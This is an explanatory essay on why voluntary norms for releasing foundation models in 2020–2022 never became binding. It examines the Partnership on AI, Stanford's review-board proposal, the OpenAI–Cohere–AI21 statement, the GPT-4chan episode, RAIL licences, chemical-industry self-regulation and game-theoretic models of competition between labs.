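# Why the voluntary release norms for foundation models of 2020–2022 never became binding

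## What was proposed from 2020 to 2022, and what would have made it binding

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, such as a large part of the public internet, that people can adapt to many tasks. The usual example is GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of a text, but it could also answer questions, translate and summarise. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM).

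Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. A developer that wants to keep control can instead offer access through an API (application programming interface). Outsiders send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's output, while the developer keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can block users.

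Between 2020 and 2022, research bodies and companies proposed shared norms for releasing foundation models, but none became an enforceable rule. The norms covered who should get access, to what, when and after which checks. The main proposals were a white paper from the Partnership on AI (May 2021), a call from Stanford's CRFM for a review board (May 2022), and a joint statement by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which sell access to language models (June 2022).

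### Release policies in 2022

Developers agreed on very little about how to release their models. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) described their positions as of May 2022. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective founded on openness, favoured broadly open release, as did Meta and BigScience, a project of more than a thousand researchers led by the company Hugging Face. OpenAI argued for release in stages and gave the general public only an API. Microsoft also ran an API, but only for a restricted set of academics. Google and DeepMind had published papers about their largest models, PaLM and Gopher, but had not released the models.

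These policies cover only part of the range of release options. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted five years of releases into six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted (the public can use the model through a website or chat program), API, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and code are released along with the weights. Even among open developers, "open" meant different things. Solaiman classes BigScience's language model BLOOM as fully open but Meta's OPT-175B as only downloadable. Releases became more closed over those years. Most language models with fewer than six billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) stayed near the open end, but most of the more powerful ones, especially from large companies, did not.

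Staged release means widening access in steps, with time or tests between them. OpenAI set the pattern in 2019 with GPT-2, releasing four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied the possible harms. Solaiman lists staging as a level of access, but it is a way of moving from one level to another. GPT-2, for example, ended up as a free download. On its project page, the Partnership on AI describes other ways to time a release. Developers may hold a model back until safeguards are ready, announce a release date in advance, or wait for an outside event, such as another group nearing publication of similar work.

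Gated release means giving access only through the developer's servers, or only to applicants the developer approves. Models released this way can still leak. Approved researchers can pass files to colleagues, as Solaiman points out, and the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the company Stability AI, leaked 12 days after the firm first offered a hosted version. Many options between an API and a download also remain unused. Sastry, in *Beyond "Release" vs. "Not Release"* (2021), suggested giving approved auditors full access to a model's internals and letting researchers submit analysis jobs remotely, as they already do with some health data.

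### The three proposals

Each of the three texts covers a different act. The Partnership on AI wrote about publishing research, Liang and colleagues at Stanford about giving outside researchers access to models, and the companies about serving customers. The Stanford proposal uses "release" only for research access and excludes products for end users. It is the only one of the three that directly addresses who gets a model.

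Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) grew out of the release of GPT-2. OpenAI wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it was working with the Partnership, a multistakeholder body whose members included technology companies, on norms for publishing machine-learning research. The options included staged release and internal review. In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS began requiring authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work. The Partnership's paper followed in 2021, after two years of workshops. It makes two recommendations each for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Researchers should state in their papers what the work adds, why they did it, what might follow from it and how much computing it used, and should make discussion of consequences a normal part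 of research. Research leaders should review possible harms early in a project and commend people who identify them. Conferences and journals should assess how seriously authors have engaged with consequences and set up a separate review for papers that look dangerous.

Model release is only a minor part of this. The Partnership listed staged release as one remedy for a paper that reviewers have flagged as risky, along with redacting parts of it or restricting its code to vetted people. It wanted such measures only in rare cases, and held that publishing as widely as possible is the responsible choice for most research. It left protocols for deploying products to later work.

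Stanford's proposal was a blog post of 17 May 2022 by Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich. They argued that developers should not each set their release policies alone, because a single unsafe release could harm everyone, and developers who do not share what they learn will each rediscover the same harms, to their own and society's detriment. Citing a 2019 paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, they also described a collective-action problem in which all would gain from restraint but each gains by moving fast. They said a release policy must settle what to release, to whom, when and how. They proposed widening access from trusted colleagues to approved applicants to the general public, with each step depending on conditions such as enough time for analysis and the model meeting a safety standard.

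To work out what those conditions should be, they proposed a foundation models review board that would consider requests for access case by case. A developer would announce which models were available and what research it most wanted. A researcher would then submit a two- or three-page proposal describing the project's goals, the kind of access it needed and a plan for handling ethical and security risks. At least three board members, including one from the developer, would review the proposal, and the board would recommend approval, rejection or deferral. The developer would make the final decision and, if it approved, provide the model or data. Norms would emerge from these decisions, so nobody would have to write a code in advance.

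Oddly, the board in this design vets the researcher who asks for access rather than the developer. A developer enters the process by posting a call for proposals, so the board would never have reviewed a company that put its weights on the internet, or one that published a paper and kept the model private. These were the two extremes of the split that had originally worried Liang and colleagues.

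The companies' statement, OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), came out sixteen days later. In it, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs asked providers of language models to prohibit misuse such as spam and fraud, and to enforce the prohibition with rate limits, content filters and approval of customers' applications. They also asked providers to evaluate their models, reduce harmful behaviour and document known weaknesses. The remaining principles were to build diverse teams, publish lessons about safety and misuse, and treat the workers who review model outputs decently. None of the principles covers when a developer should withhold a model. The three companies drew them from their experience with APIs and hoped they would be useful "regardless of release strategy", but a developer that has published its weights cannot apply some of them, such as rate limits.

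Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, supplied approving quotations for the announcement but committed to nothing themselves. Google called the text "a thoughtful step taken by these AI providers", attributing the step to other companies. EleutherAI, Meta and Hugging Face, whose practice differed most from that of the signatories, appear neither as signatories nor as supporters.

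### Four tests of a binding norm

A norm is binding when it specifies who must comply, someone checks that they do, breaking it carries a penalty, and they cannot escape it simply by declining to take part. US rules on experiments with human subjects are an example. They apply to institutions that take federal research money. An institutional review board checks the research plan, and an institution that ignores the rules risks losing its funding. An institution can opt out by giving up the money, but that is a substantial loss.

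| Text | Identified duty-holder | Check on compliance | Cost of breach | No free exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, May 2021 | Partly: roles, no named organisations | Only at conferences that adopt it | A rejected paper, at conferences that adopt it | Fails |
| Liang and colleagues, May 2022 | Partly: developers that choose to join | Partly: the board sees decisions on proposals | Publicity at most | Fails |
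| OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, June 2022 | Partly: language-model providers in general | None | None | Fails |

The Partnership on AI's recommendations could become binding only through conferences. If a conference adopted them, its reviewers could mark a paper down for ignoring consequences, and the separate review could delay or refuse publication. Researchers would have a strong reason to comply, since papers lead to jobs, grants and prestige. But this would affect only people who want a conference's approval, and the Partnership conceded that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review entirely. For work outside that system, it could only encourage authors to add the information voluntarily. It did not bind its own members either, and its white paper carries a notice that it should not be read as the view of any specific member.

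Stanford's board comes closest to a check on developers, but it would have had no veto. After the board has deliberated, the developer "makes a final decision to approve, reject, or defer the proposal." If a developer departed from the board's advice, Liang and colleagues wrote, "this fact would be transparent to the wider community". Bad publicity can hurt a company, so this would have put some pressure on developers. But Liang and colleagues left open whether proposals, reviews and decisions should be public at all, and recommended only a default of transparency that good reasons for confidentiality could override. They also expected that discussion would sometimes change a developer's mind. That may well be true, but a developer could still reject the board's advice or stop posting calls.

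The joint statement fails more plainly. Its signatories describe it as "a preliminary set of best practices" and say they expect the recommendations "to change significantly over time". Under its passage on enforcement, providers should build systems that make customers follow the providers' guidelines. The signatories name no one to monitor providers or make them comply, and they commit themselves to little beyond updating the principles and continuing to work with one another and with others.

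### Whether binding was ever the aim

One could reasonably object that a document never meant to bind anyone cannot fail by not binding them. The texts support this objection well. The Partnership called its recommendations a first step and a basis for further discussion. Liang and colleagues did not expect consensus, and said they were asking how the community should decide, not what a good release policy would be. Norms in other fields have often started as advice, and a 2021 proposal that opened with penalties would probably have found no signatories.

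This defence of the joint statement mostly works. The companies said they hoped other providers would "learn from and adopt" the principles, which is a hope for imitation. One can criticise the statement for being thin without accusing it of missing a target its signatories never set.

The Partnership wanted the field to move beyond imitation, though not quickly. It suggested that informal reviews inside laboratories would reveal practical problems and so "inform the design of more formal accountability mechanisms". It asked the field to consider sorting research by risk, as the life sciences do with biosafety levels, and to explore a counterpart to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US body that advises on biological research open to misuse. The US government set up that board after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that year, and the Partnership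 thought it better not to wait for an equivalent event in AI. It also had doubts about the model. In one case the board advised redacting parts of some research, then reversed itself when it received a revised manuscript, so nobody learned whether the first recommendation would have held. An advisory body of this kind would not have made the norms binding, but it would have been a step towards formal oversight.

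CRFM researchers were the most explicit about what would make norms binding. Their 2021 report, with Bommasani as first author and Liang as last, held that creating norms for deployed models "will require institutionalization in funding structures", and in model repositories, conference submissions and grant requirements. These are all points at which someone can refuse funding, hosting or publication. The 2022 blog post calls for norms that "govern" release. Liang went further in a conversation with a Stanford colleague, recorded in *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022). He hoped the companies' statement would be followed by standards like those in other industries, under which "unless your model passes certain safety standards, you just cannot deploy it." He also wanted companies to commit to targets by a date, as countries do with carbon emissions, and compared separate release policies to each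 country deciding on climate change by itself.

A ban on deploying a model that fails its tests would be a binding norm, provided someone could impose it. Liang was speaking for himself, and about deployment, which the review board did not cover. He offered no mechanism and said that how to do it was "still kind of up in the air". Potts said more bluntly that guidelines are unenforceable, and thought the important questions would be settled in contracts between a provider and its customers. Liang replied that the hard part is writing a term specific enough for anyone to verify, because people can use these models for tasks that nobody has thought of yet. A regulator would have faced that difficulty as much as a voluntary board.

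So "failure" is about right for Stanford's proposal, because its proposers wanted a working institution and at least one of them wanted hard limits to follow. The word is too strong for the joint statement, and the Partnership falls somewhere in between.

### What became of the texts

The Partnership asked for feedback to shape "future iterations" of its recommendations. Its project page presents the 2021 white paper as the product of the work on publication norms, lists no second edition, and gives an email address for organisations that want to use the paper. The page also includes tools that the Partnership described as works in progress, such as a list of questions for researchers to ask before they publish.

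The companies had promised to update the joint statement, but OpenAI's page still carries the wording of 2 June 2022. AI21 Labs' *Best practices for deploying language models* opens with the same wording, though the page now has a banner for Maestro, a much later product. Each company may have revised its own usage policies many times since, but the shared text has stayed the same. Talking to Potts in June 2022, Liang called the statement an opening move and said that "not much has happened" since.

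Nobody appears to have set up the review board. CRFM would have had every reason to announce one, but *Year in Review 2022*, a detailed account of the centre's work that year by Wornow, Bhaskhar and colleagues, including Liang, reports under governance only that the centre had published articles in favour of community norms. Better evidence comes from Solaiman, who was outside the centre. Liang and colleagues thanked her for comments on their draft, so she knew the plan. In February 2023 she wrote that discussions of safe release had "no standards body or default convener", and that the Partnership's and Stanford's initiatives had "made space for discussion".

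The people thanked include Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Iason Gabriel of DeepMind, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, so people from the open, API-only and closed camps had all commented on the plan before it came out. Ignorance of the proposal therefore cannot explain why no board followed, but commenting on a draft did not commit any commenter's employer to anything.

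CRFM turned its attention mainly to measurement and transparency. In June 2023 Stanford HAI (2023), the institute that houses CRFM, answered a US government request for comment on AI policy. It recommended public investment in monitoring the foundation model supply chain and in public evaluations, along with incentives for research on guardrails for open models. It did not recommend a review board. About a year after ChatGPT's launch, Liang wrote in *Transparency for Foundation Models* that transparency in AI, which the board was meant to increase, was declining.

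The centre did eventually name an advisory board, but it does not review releases. Stanford HAI describes the board's task as guiding the team that runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about their models. By then, the argument over open weights had also reached policymakers. When CRFM and Princeton University held a workshop on open foundation models in 2023, the debate in Brussels and Washington was over whether governments should regulate them, according to Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023). The workshop's policy speakers discussed registration, licensing and the reporting of harmful incidents.

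## Who could have enforced a release norm

To enforce a release norm, someone must control something developers want and be willing to withhold it. Solaiman noted in 2023 that there was no standards body or default convener. This also explains much of the lack of enforcement, because nobody was in a position to write rules that could be enforced. Researchers also disagreed about the underlying duty. By Solaiman's account, only about half of those working on natural language processing thought professionals should be responsible if they release a system and others misuse it.

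Several existing organisations had some means of enforcing a release norm. The Partnership on AI could refuse membership, conferences could refuse papers, and funders could refuse grants. Hosts such as Hugging Face, whose website stores and distributes most openly released models, could refuse to carry a model. Licensors could refuse permission to use a model, and a government could make release illegal.

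### Membership, publication and money

The Partnership on AI did not enforce its recommendations on its members. An expelled company would have lost little besides some goodwill, and competition law limits how severely an industry body can punish its members. Independent programmers were not members, so the Partnership could not have threatened them with expulsion.

Conferences had more leverage, which NeurIPS used in 2020 when it made impact statements compulsory and let reviewers refer papers with ethical problems to specialist ethics reviewers. In 2021 it replaced the compulsory statement with a question about negative societal impacts, in a checklist that authors complete when they submit. Both policies required authors to write something about the consequences of their work, but not to withhold a model.

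Conference review also came too late to act as a check on release. OpenAI presented its GPT-3 paper at NeurIPS in December 2020, six months after it had started offering the model through an API. A rejection would have embarrassed the company, but it had already decided how to give people access. McDuff and others who study AI licences have noted that the AI conference AAAI later offered its authors a licence that limits a model to research use. Authors could choose whether to use it.

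Funders have the strongest record of enforcing norms in other fields. University ethics boards, for example, bind researchers because research funding depends on them. But the companies training the largest models paid for them with revenue and investors' money, so a condition on grants would not have affected them. It could have applied to BigScience, which trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, but BigScience was already among the developers taking the most care to prevent misuse.

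### GPT-4chan

In early June 2022, within days of the joint statement by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, the field faced a case that hardly anyone defended. Yannic Kilcher, known for YouTube videos explaining AI papers, had created GPT-4chan by further training GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, on posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. According to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*, he used more than three years of posts from /pol/, the forum's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist and sexist abuse.

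Kilcher then used the model to run bots on the same board without telling its users. The Next Web reported that they left more than 15,000 replies in one day, over a tenth of everything posted there. He upgraded the bots and ran them for another day, bringing the total to more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it.

According to The Gradient, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, two of the four people who had proposed the Stanford review board, circulated a statement on 21 June condemning the deployment. By 5 July it had 360 signatories, including people whose employers had quite different release policies. Among them were the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau of Meta AI, Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere.

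They agreed on a fairly narrow point, that Kilcher was wrong to use the bot to post deceptively and hatefully on a public forum. Liang and Reich admitted that the AI community had no norms for developing and deploying such models responsibly, but thought its members should still condemn clearly irresponsible conduct. They accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it. They did not say whether Kilcher should have published the weights, which a release norm would have had to address.

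Kilcher called the episode a prank and light-hearted trolling. He argued his case more seriously on the model's Hugging Face page, where KCramer had asked in a discussion thread titled *Decision to Post* why he let the model make 30,000 unfiltered posts. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, wrote in the thread that no ethics board would have approved an experiment that exposed teenagers to such material without their consent. She wanted a registration system like those for medical data, in which applicants describe their research and sign an agreement before they get access.

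Kilcher challenged her to name a concrete harm that came from access to GPT-4chan and would be impossible with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". He added that the bot experiment had nothing to do with Hugging Face, which only stored the model. Fortune (2022) quoted him complaining that he had already asked her twice.

This fails as a defence of the posting, since the posting had already happened and the people on the board had not consented to it. It is a better defence of publishing the weights, because anyone with the forum's posts and some computing power could have repeated Kilcher's training on GPT-J. But another user in the thread reasonably replied that GPT-4chan was unusually prone to produce abuse, and that a person with the weights could automate that abuse on a scale no one could reach by typing prompts into a web page. Kilcher had just demonstrated this. Neither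 side could point to an agreed threshold for how much extra risk justifies restricting a model.

Some researchers disliked the condemnation without defending the bots. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, Dustin Tran, a research scientist at Google Brain, opposed the unrestricted deployment but saw "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" in a letter against one independent researcher. He wanted something more civil and actionable. Tran had a point about the target, because condemning one person working alone was easier than agreeing on what the signatories' own employers should do with much more capable models.

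The statement publicly censured Kilcher but carried no sanction. Liang and Reich did not ask conferences to exclude him or Hugging Face to remove his model, and the signatories did not promise to stop working with him. His Hugging Face profile remained online, with two other models and a paper from 2023. The censure may have deterred other people from similar stunts, though this effect cannot be measured. But it could only work on someone who cared what the signatories thought, and Kilcher, who advertised "the most horrible model on the internet", probably did not.

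### Hugging Face as an enforcer

Hugging Face did impose a sanction, after some hesitation. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote in the thread that the company would have tried to talk Kilcher out of the bot experiment if he had asked. But after a long internal debate, it had decided to keep the model, on two conditions. The documentation and Kilcher's video had to warn clearly about the model's problems, and the tool for trying it in a browser had to stay off. Delangue thought researchers could learn from the model. It had also scored higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers, which he took as a sign that the test had flaws.

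Users replied that switching off the browser tool did not address the danger, because the people to worry about would download the weights. Several asked Hugging Face to block downloads until it had finished a planned feature for restricting access. The company rushed the feature out on 7 June and applied it to GPT-4chan. Fortune reported that people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times by then. Hugging Face later closed access altogether. *The Strange Saga of GPT-4chan*, a forum post, quotes the banner on the model's page as "Access to this model has been disabled".

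Hugging Face restricted the model two weeks before Liang and Reich circulated their statement, so the 360 signatures had no part in that first decision. The company was responding to users and to its own staff's doubts. It also had no settled policy to apply. Delangue admitted that the company was "still just scratching the surface when it comes to ethics reviews", and it built its enforcement tool during the dispute.

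It also could not recall the model. When one user complained that he could no longer load GPT-4chan for research, another posted links to copies of the files on GitHub and of the model itself on the Internet Archive, which he had made because he thought the model should stay available. Solaiman, who was at Hugging Face, later wrote that gating a download still creates a barrier, even though files can leak. That seems true of GPT-4chan too, since casual users would now have to go looking for a copy, even if a link was enough for someone determined to get one.

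A model host such as Hugging Face has power over people who depend on it to help others find their models. It has much less over a large company that can distribute weights from its own website, and none over one that keeps its weights and sells access through an API. Even if Hugging Face had adopted a strict release policy in 2022, it could not have made Google open a model to researchers or decided which customers OpenAI served.

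### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Developers who wanted to publish weights but restrict their use could adopt a RAIL ("responsible AI licence"), which forbids listed uses of a model. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, a 2020 paper, presented such licences as a way to make responsible use "legally enforceable", which ethical guidelines were not. BLOOM and Stable Diffusion, both released in the summer of 2022, were the first widely used models to carry one.

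BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to break the law, harass others, spread verifiably false information or predict whether someone will commit a crime, among other things. Users may otherwise modify BLOOM and share it, but on paper they must pass on the same restrictions to the next user.

RAIL licences spread quickly on Hugging Face's model hub. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, found that they covered 209 models in September 2022, 1% of those with any licence, and 41,700, or 24%, by January 2024. Image generation was the most common use among these models because so many people were adapting Stable Diffusion. Some of the growth therefore probably came from developers inheriting the terms of the model they had built on.

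The share has since fallen. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) found restrictions on use in 12.1% of about 650,000 licensed models, against 61.5% with ordinary open-source licences. That is roughly 79,000 restricted models. If the two counts are comparable, the number has nearly doubled while the share has halved. McDuff and colleagues, some of whom helped to invent these licences, describe the trend as growing adoption, but developers were also choosing unrestricted licences faster.

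Most of these licences rest on copyright. The owner of a work lets others copy it on certain conditions. A user who breaks a condition loses that permission, and the owner can then sue for damages or ask a court to order the user to stop. Only the owner can do this. A woman harassed by someone using a licensed model is not a party to the licence and usually cannot invoke it. Enforcement would therefore fall to a developer who has given the model away, and who would have to find the violator and pay for the lawsuit.

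A developer that sued might also lose. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights are largely not copyrightable. US copyright protects human authorship, but a training process produces the weights without anyone choosing the individual numbers. If nobody owns a copyright in them, there may be nothing to license. The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but someone who got the files from a third party may never have agreed to a contract. US copyright law can also override contract claims that would recreate the rights it withholds. Henderson and Lemley see little help for developers in the statutes against hacking and breaking digital locks. Courts had still not settled whether weights are copyrightable by August 2026, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight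 Foundation Models* (2026).

Henderson and Lemley found almost no enforcement. People often break the terms on AI models, yet no developer had sued for damages or an injunction. Some had suspended accounts, which works only when the user needs the developer's servers. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues likewise described the clauses as untested in court. AI Productivity reported in 2026 that Meta had since sent a legal notice over software built on its Llama models, which carry Meta's own restrictive licence, but no lawsuit over a RAIL licence appears to have become public by late 2026.

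One reason may be that developers rarely know who is breaking the terms. Software companies can scan code for licensed components, but these scans do not show how someone uses a model, and McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". They suggest fingerprinting models, watermarking outputs and creating channels for public complaints. These measures would help a licensor find violators but would not settle whether the licence is enforceable.

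Better tools would not solve a more basic problem, which is that a RAIL licence restricts the people who use a model but the developer decides whether to attach one. The Chinese company DeepSeek put restrictions on its V3 model, then released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. Stable Diffusion's developers moved from a RAIL licence to an open-source one and back. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found permissive licences on 61.4% of the 500 top models it examined. EleutherAI had released GPT-J under one of these, the Apache licence, so it had no grounds to object when Kilcher, a YouTuber, turned the model into GPT-4chan. Had he started from BLOOM, the ban on harassment in its licence would have given BigScience an argument, but someone there would still have had to decide to sue him.

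### Voluntary schemes with and without sanctions

Even without sanctions, companies might follow a shared code because their peers do, because managers come to believe in it, or because they learn something useful from it. The chemical industry is a good test because it ran a large voluntary programme for years while the US government collected data on its plants' emissions.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, set up Responsible Care in 1989, after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to run programmes for reducing pollution, but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association,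 and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care with non-members, using government records from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Their data included 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. For each facility, they added up emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a facility of that size, in that branch of the industry, would normally emit that year. The difference between actual and expected emissions showed how clean or dirty the facility was for its kind. They averaged these differences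 across each firm's facilities to track whether the firm improved from year to year.

Firms that joined Responsible Care in 1990 were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more than similar firms. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, however, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. This method controls for lasting differences between firms, but its estimate of the programme's effect relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to conclude that Responsible Care made members worse. They were more confident that it had not made them improve faster than other firms.

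The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Its rate of improvement rose after 1990, but the increase came from firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing public attention to the firms that had not joined. The data call for caution, because members may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would make them look dirtier, and the statistical models explain only a small part of why some firms improved more than others. The study also covers only one industry, and pollution is easier to measure than the risks of a language model. But that difference gives little reason to expect voluntary norms to work better in AI. King and Lenox could detect the programme's failure only because the law required plants to report their emissions, and AI developers in 2022 had no such duty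 to report on their releases.

They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the scholar Joseph Rees had credited with making US nuclear plants much safer. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, which may explain some of the improvement. Still, plant operators knew that if they ignored the institute, the regulator could shut them down.

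The chemical industry eventually moved in the same direction. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002). *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a later Tuck School of Business retrospective by a co-author of the study, cites a federal report that credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme. The retrospective concludes that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance.

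Most voluntary AI schemes have no way to enforce their norms, as far as their published texts show. Gutierrez and Marchant (2021), in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, collected 634 programmes from 2001 to 2019 that set expectations for AI that governments could not enforce. Only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Even this figure overstates enforcement, because *Soft law 2.0*, an account of the same database, counts staff training and internal procedures as mechanisms, and a company can train its staff without facing any penalty for breaking a norm. Only 16 of the programmes were certification or voluntary compliance schemes, and 12 were voluntary moratoriums or bans.

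The database ends before the release proposals of 2021 and 2022, and a published text can understate what an organisation does in private. Still, the database makes those proposals look normal for their time. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* draws a more hopeful lesson from the same research. Using stem-cell research as its example, it argues that voluntary rules work better when people regard them as legitimate and someone can enforce them indirectly. *Soft law 2.0* lists what such an enforcer might control, including insurance cover, grants and publication in leading journals. An AI company that sells access to its own model can do without grants and journal publication. Insurance might have had more effect, but none of the three release proposals mentioned insurers.

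That left governments, which can fine a company or forbid a release without the company's consent. Between 2020 and 2022 neither the US nor the EU had a law governing the release of foundation models, so the proposers had no equivalent of the nuclear regulator to enforce their norms. Some later laws created regulators that can impose penalties, but the US federal government still relied on companies' consent in June 2026. Executive Order 14409 invites companies to submit unreleased frontier models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. It rules out mandatory licensing, and the Federation of American Scientists calls it "a textbook example of soft law".

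## Competition between labs and the incentive to release

Without a regulator, a release norm could survive only if developers found it worth keeping. A common explanation for why they did not is that a lab loses time to its competitors if it waits for more tests, so no lab waits. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield worked out this argument in detail in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three were at OpenAI. Liang and colleagues cited the paper when they proposed their review board.

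### The argument for a race to the bottom

Askell and colleagues call development responsible when most people would tolerate the remaining risk of harm and accept the evidence about that risk. In practice, a company has to test its systems, study their likely effects on society before release, and be willing to delay a release or abandon a project. This definition covers more than release norms, but it includes any norm of delaying a release.

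According to this argument, safety testing and research take money and time that a company may never earn back through higher sales or fewer lawsuits. The time matters most if being first is valuable. The first company to offer a new kind of system can win customers who then find it hard to switch, and can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do. A company that spends less on safety therefore gets ahead, which gives its rivals a reason to cut their own safety spending. Once they have all done so, they are in roughly the same order as before, but their systems are riskier.

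Speed is also valuable in pharmaceuticals, but drug companies do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive. They expected all three to be weaker in AI. Buyers, regulators and even developers cannot easily judge how safe a neural network is. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

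The argument also requires that the companies prefer the safer outcome. If they do not, the risk is still a problem for the public, but it is not a collective-action problem among the companies, because they would gain nothing by cooperating to reduce it. Askell and colleagues believed that many AI companies did want lower risk than competition would allow.

They were less sure that moving first is an advantage overall. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other markets find that these benefits often outweigh those of moving first. They therefore described their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage.

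"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make cooperation between companies easier. A company is more likely to hold back if it trusts the others to do so and if mutual restraint would bring large benefits. It is also more likely to do so if it would lose little by holding back alone, if it would gain little by going ahead while others held back, and if everyone would suffer when no one held back. The release proposals of 2021 and 2022 could have built some trust, since they encouraged developers to share plans and lessons, but they did almost nothing to reduce what a company could gain by going ahead while others held back.

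### Two labs, two games

Suppose two labs each have a new model ready and can either hold it back for further testing or release it now. The table gives the value of each outcome to a lab, in arbitrary units, under two assumptions about what the labs want.

| Outcome for a lab | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It releases alone | 4 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |
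| Both labs release | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab whose rival waits gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If the rival releases, the lab gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Releasing is better by 1 in both cases, so a lab gains by releasing even if it is certain that its rival will wait. Both labs therefore release and get 2, although both would have gotten 3 by waiting.

A penalty can change this if its expected size, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it, is greater than 1. If an enforcer catches only one breach in four, the penalty has to be more than 4. Both labs should still welcome such a rule, because neither would then release early or incur the penalty, and each would get 3 instead of 2. Askell and colleagues make the general point that companies should be willing to invest in arrangements that let them capture this gain. So competition can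 explain why a lab would not hold back alone, but not why the labs did not ask for a rule that bound them all.

In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a lab does best when both labs hold back, which brings it 4. Releasing alone brings 3, so the lab's only reason to release is the fear that its rival will. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, waiting is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and releasing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Waiting is better whenever *p* is greater than one half.

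A purely voluntary norm can therefore last in this game if each lab thinks the other is more likely than not to keep it. It can also collapse without either lab wanting it to, because two labs that expect each other to release will both release. Even a weak penalty helps. With an expected penalty of 0.5, the chance a lab must see of the other keeping the norm falls from one half to one quarter, whereas the same penalty would change nothing in the prisoner's dilemma.

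Labs find it harder to trust each other to hold back as their number grows. If a lab has four rivals, and a release by any one of them would spoil the benefit of waiting, then waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that all four hold back is above one half. If they decide independently and are equally likely to hold back, each must be at least 84% likely to do so. In 2022 the field had more developers than this, and several had already said they favoured open release.

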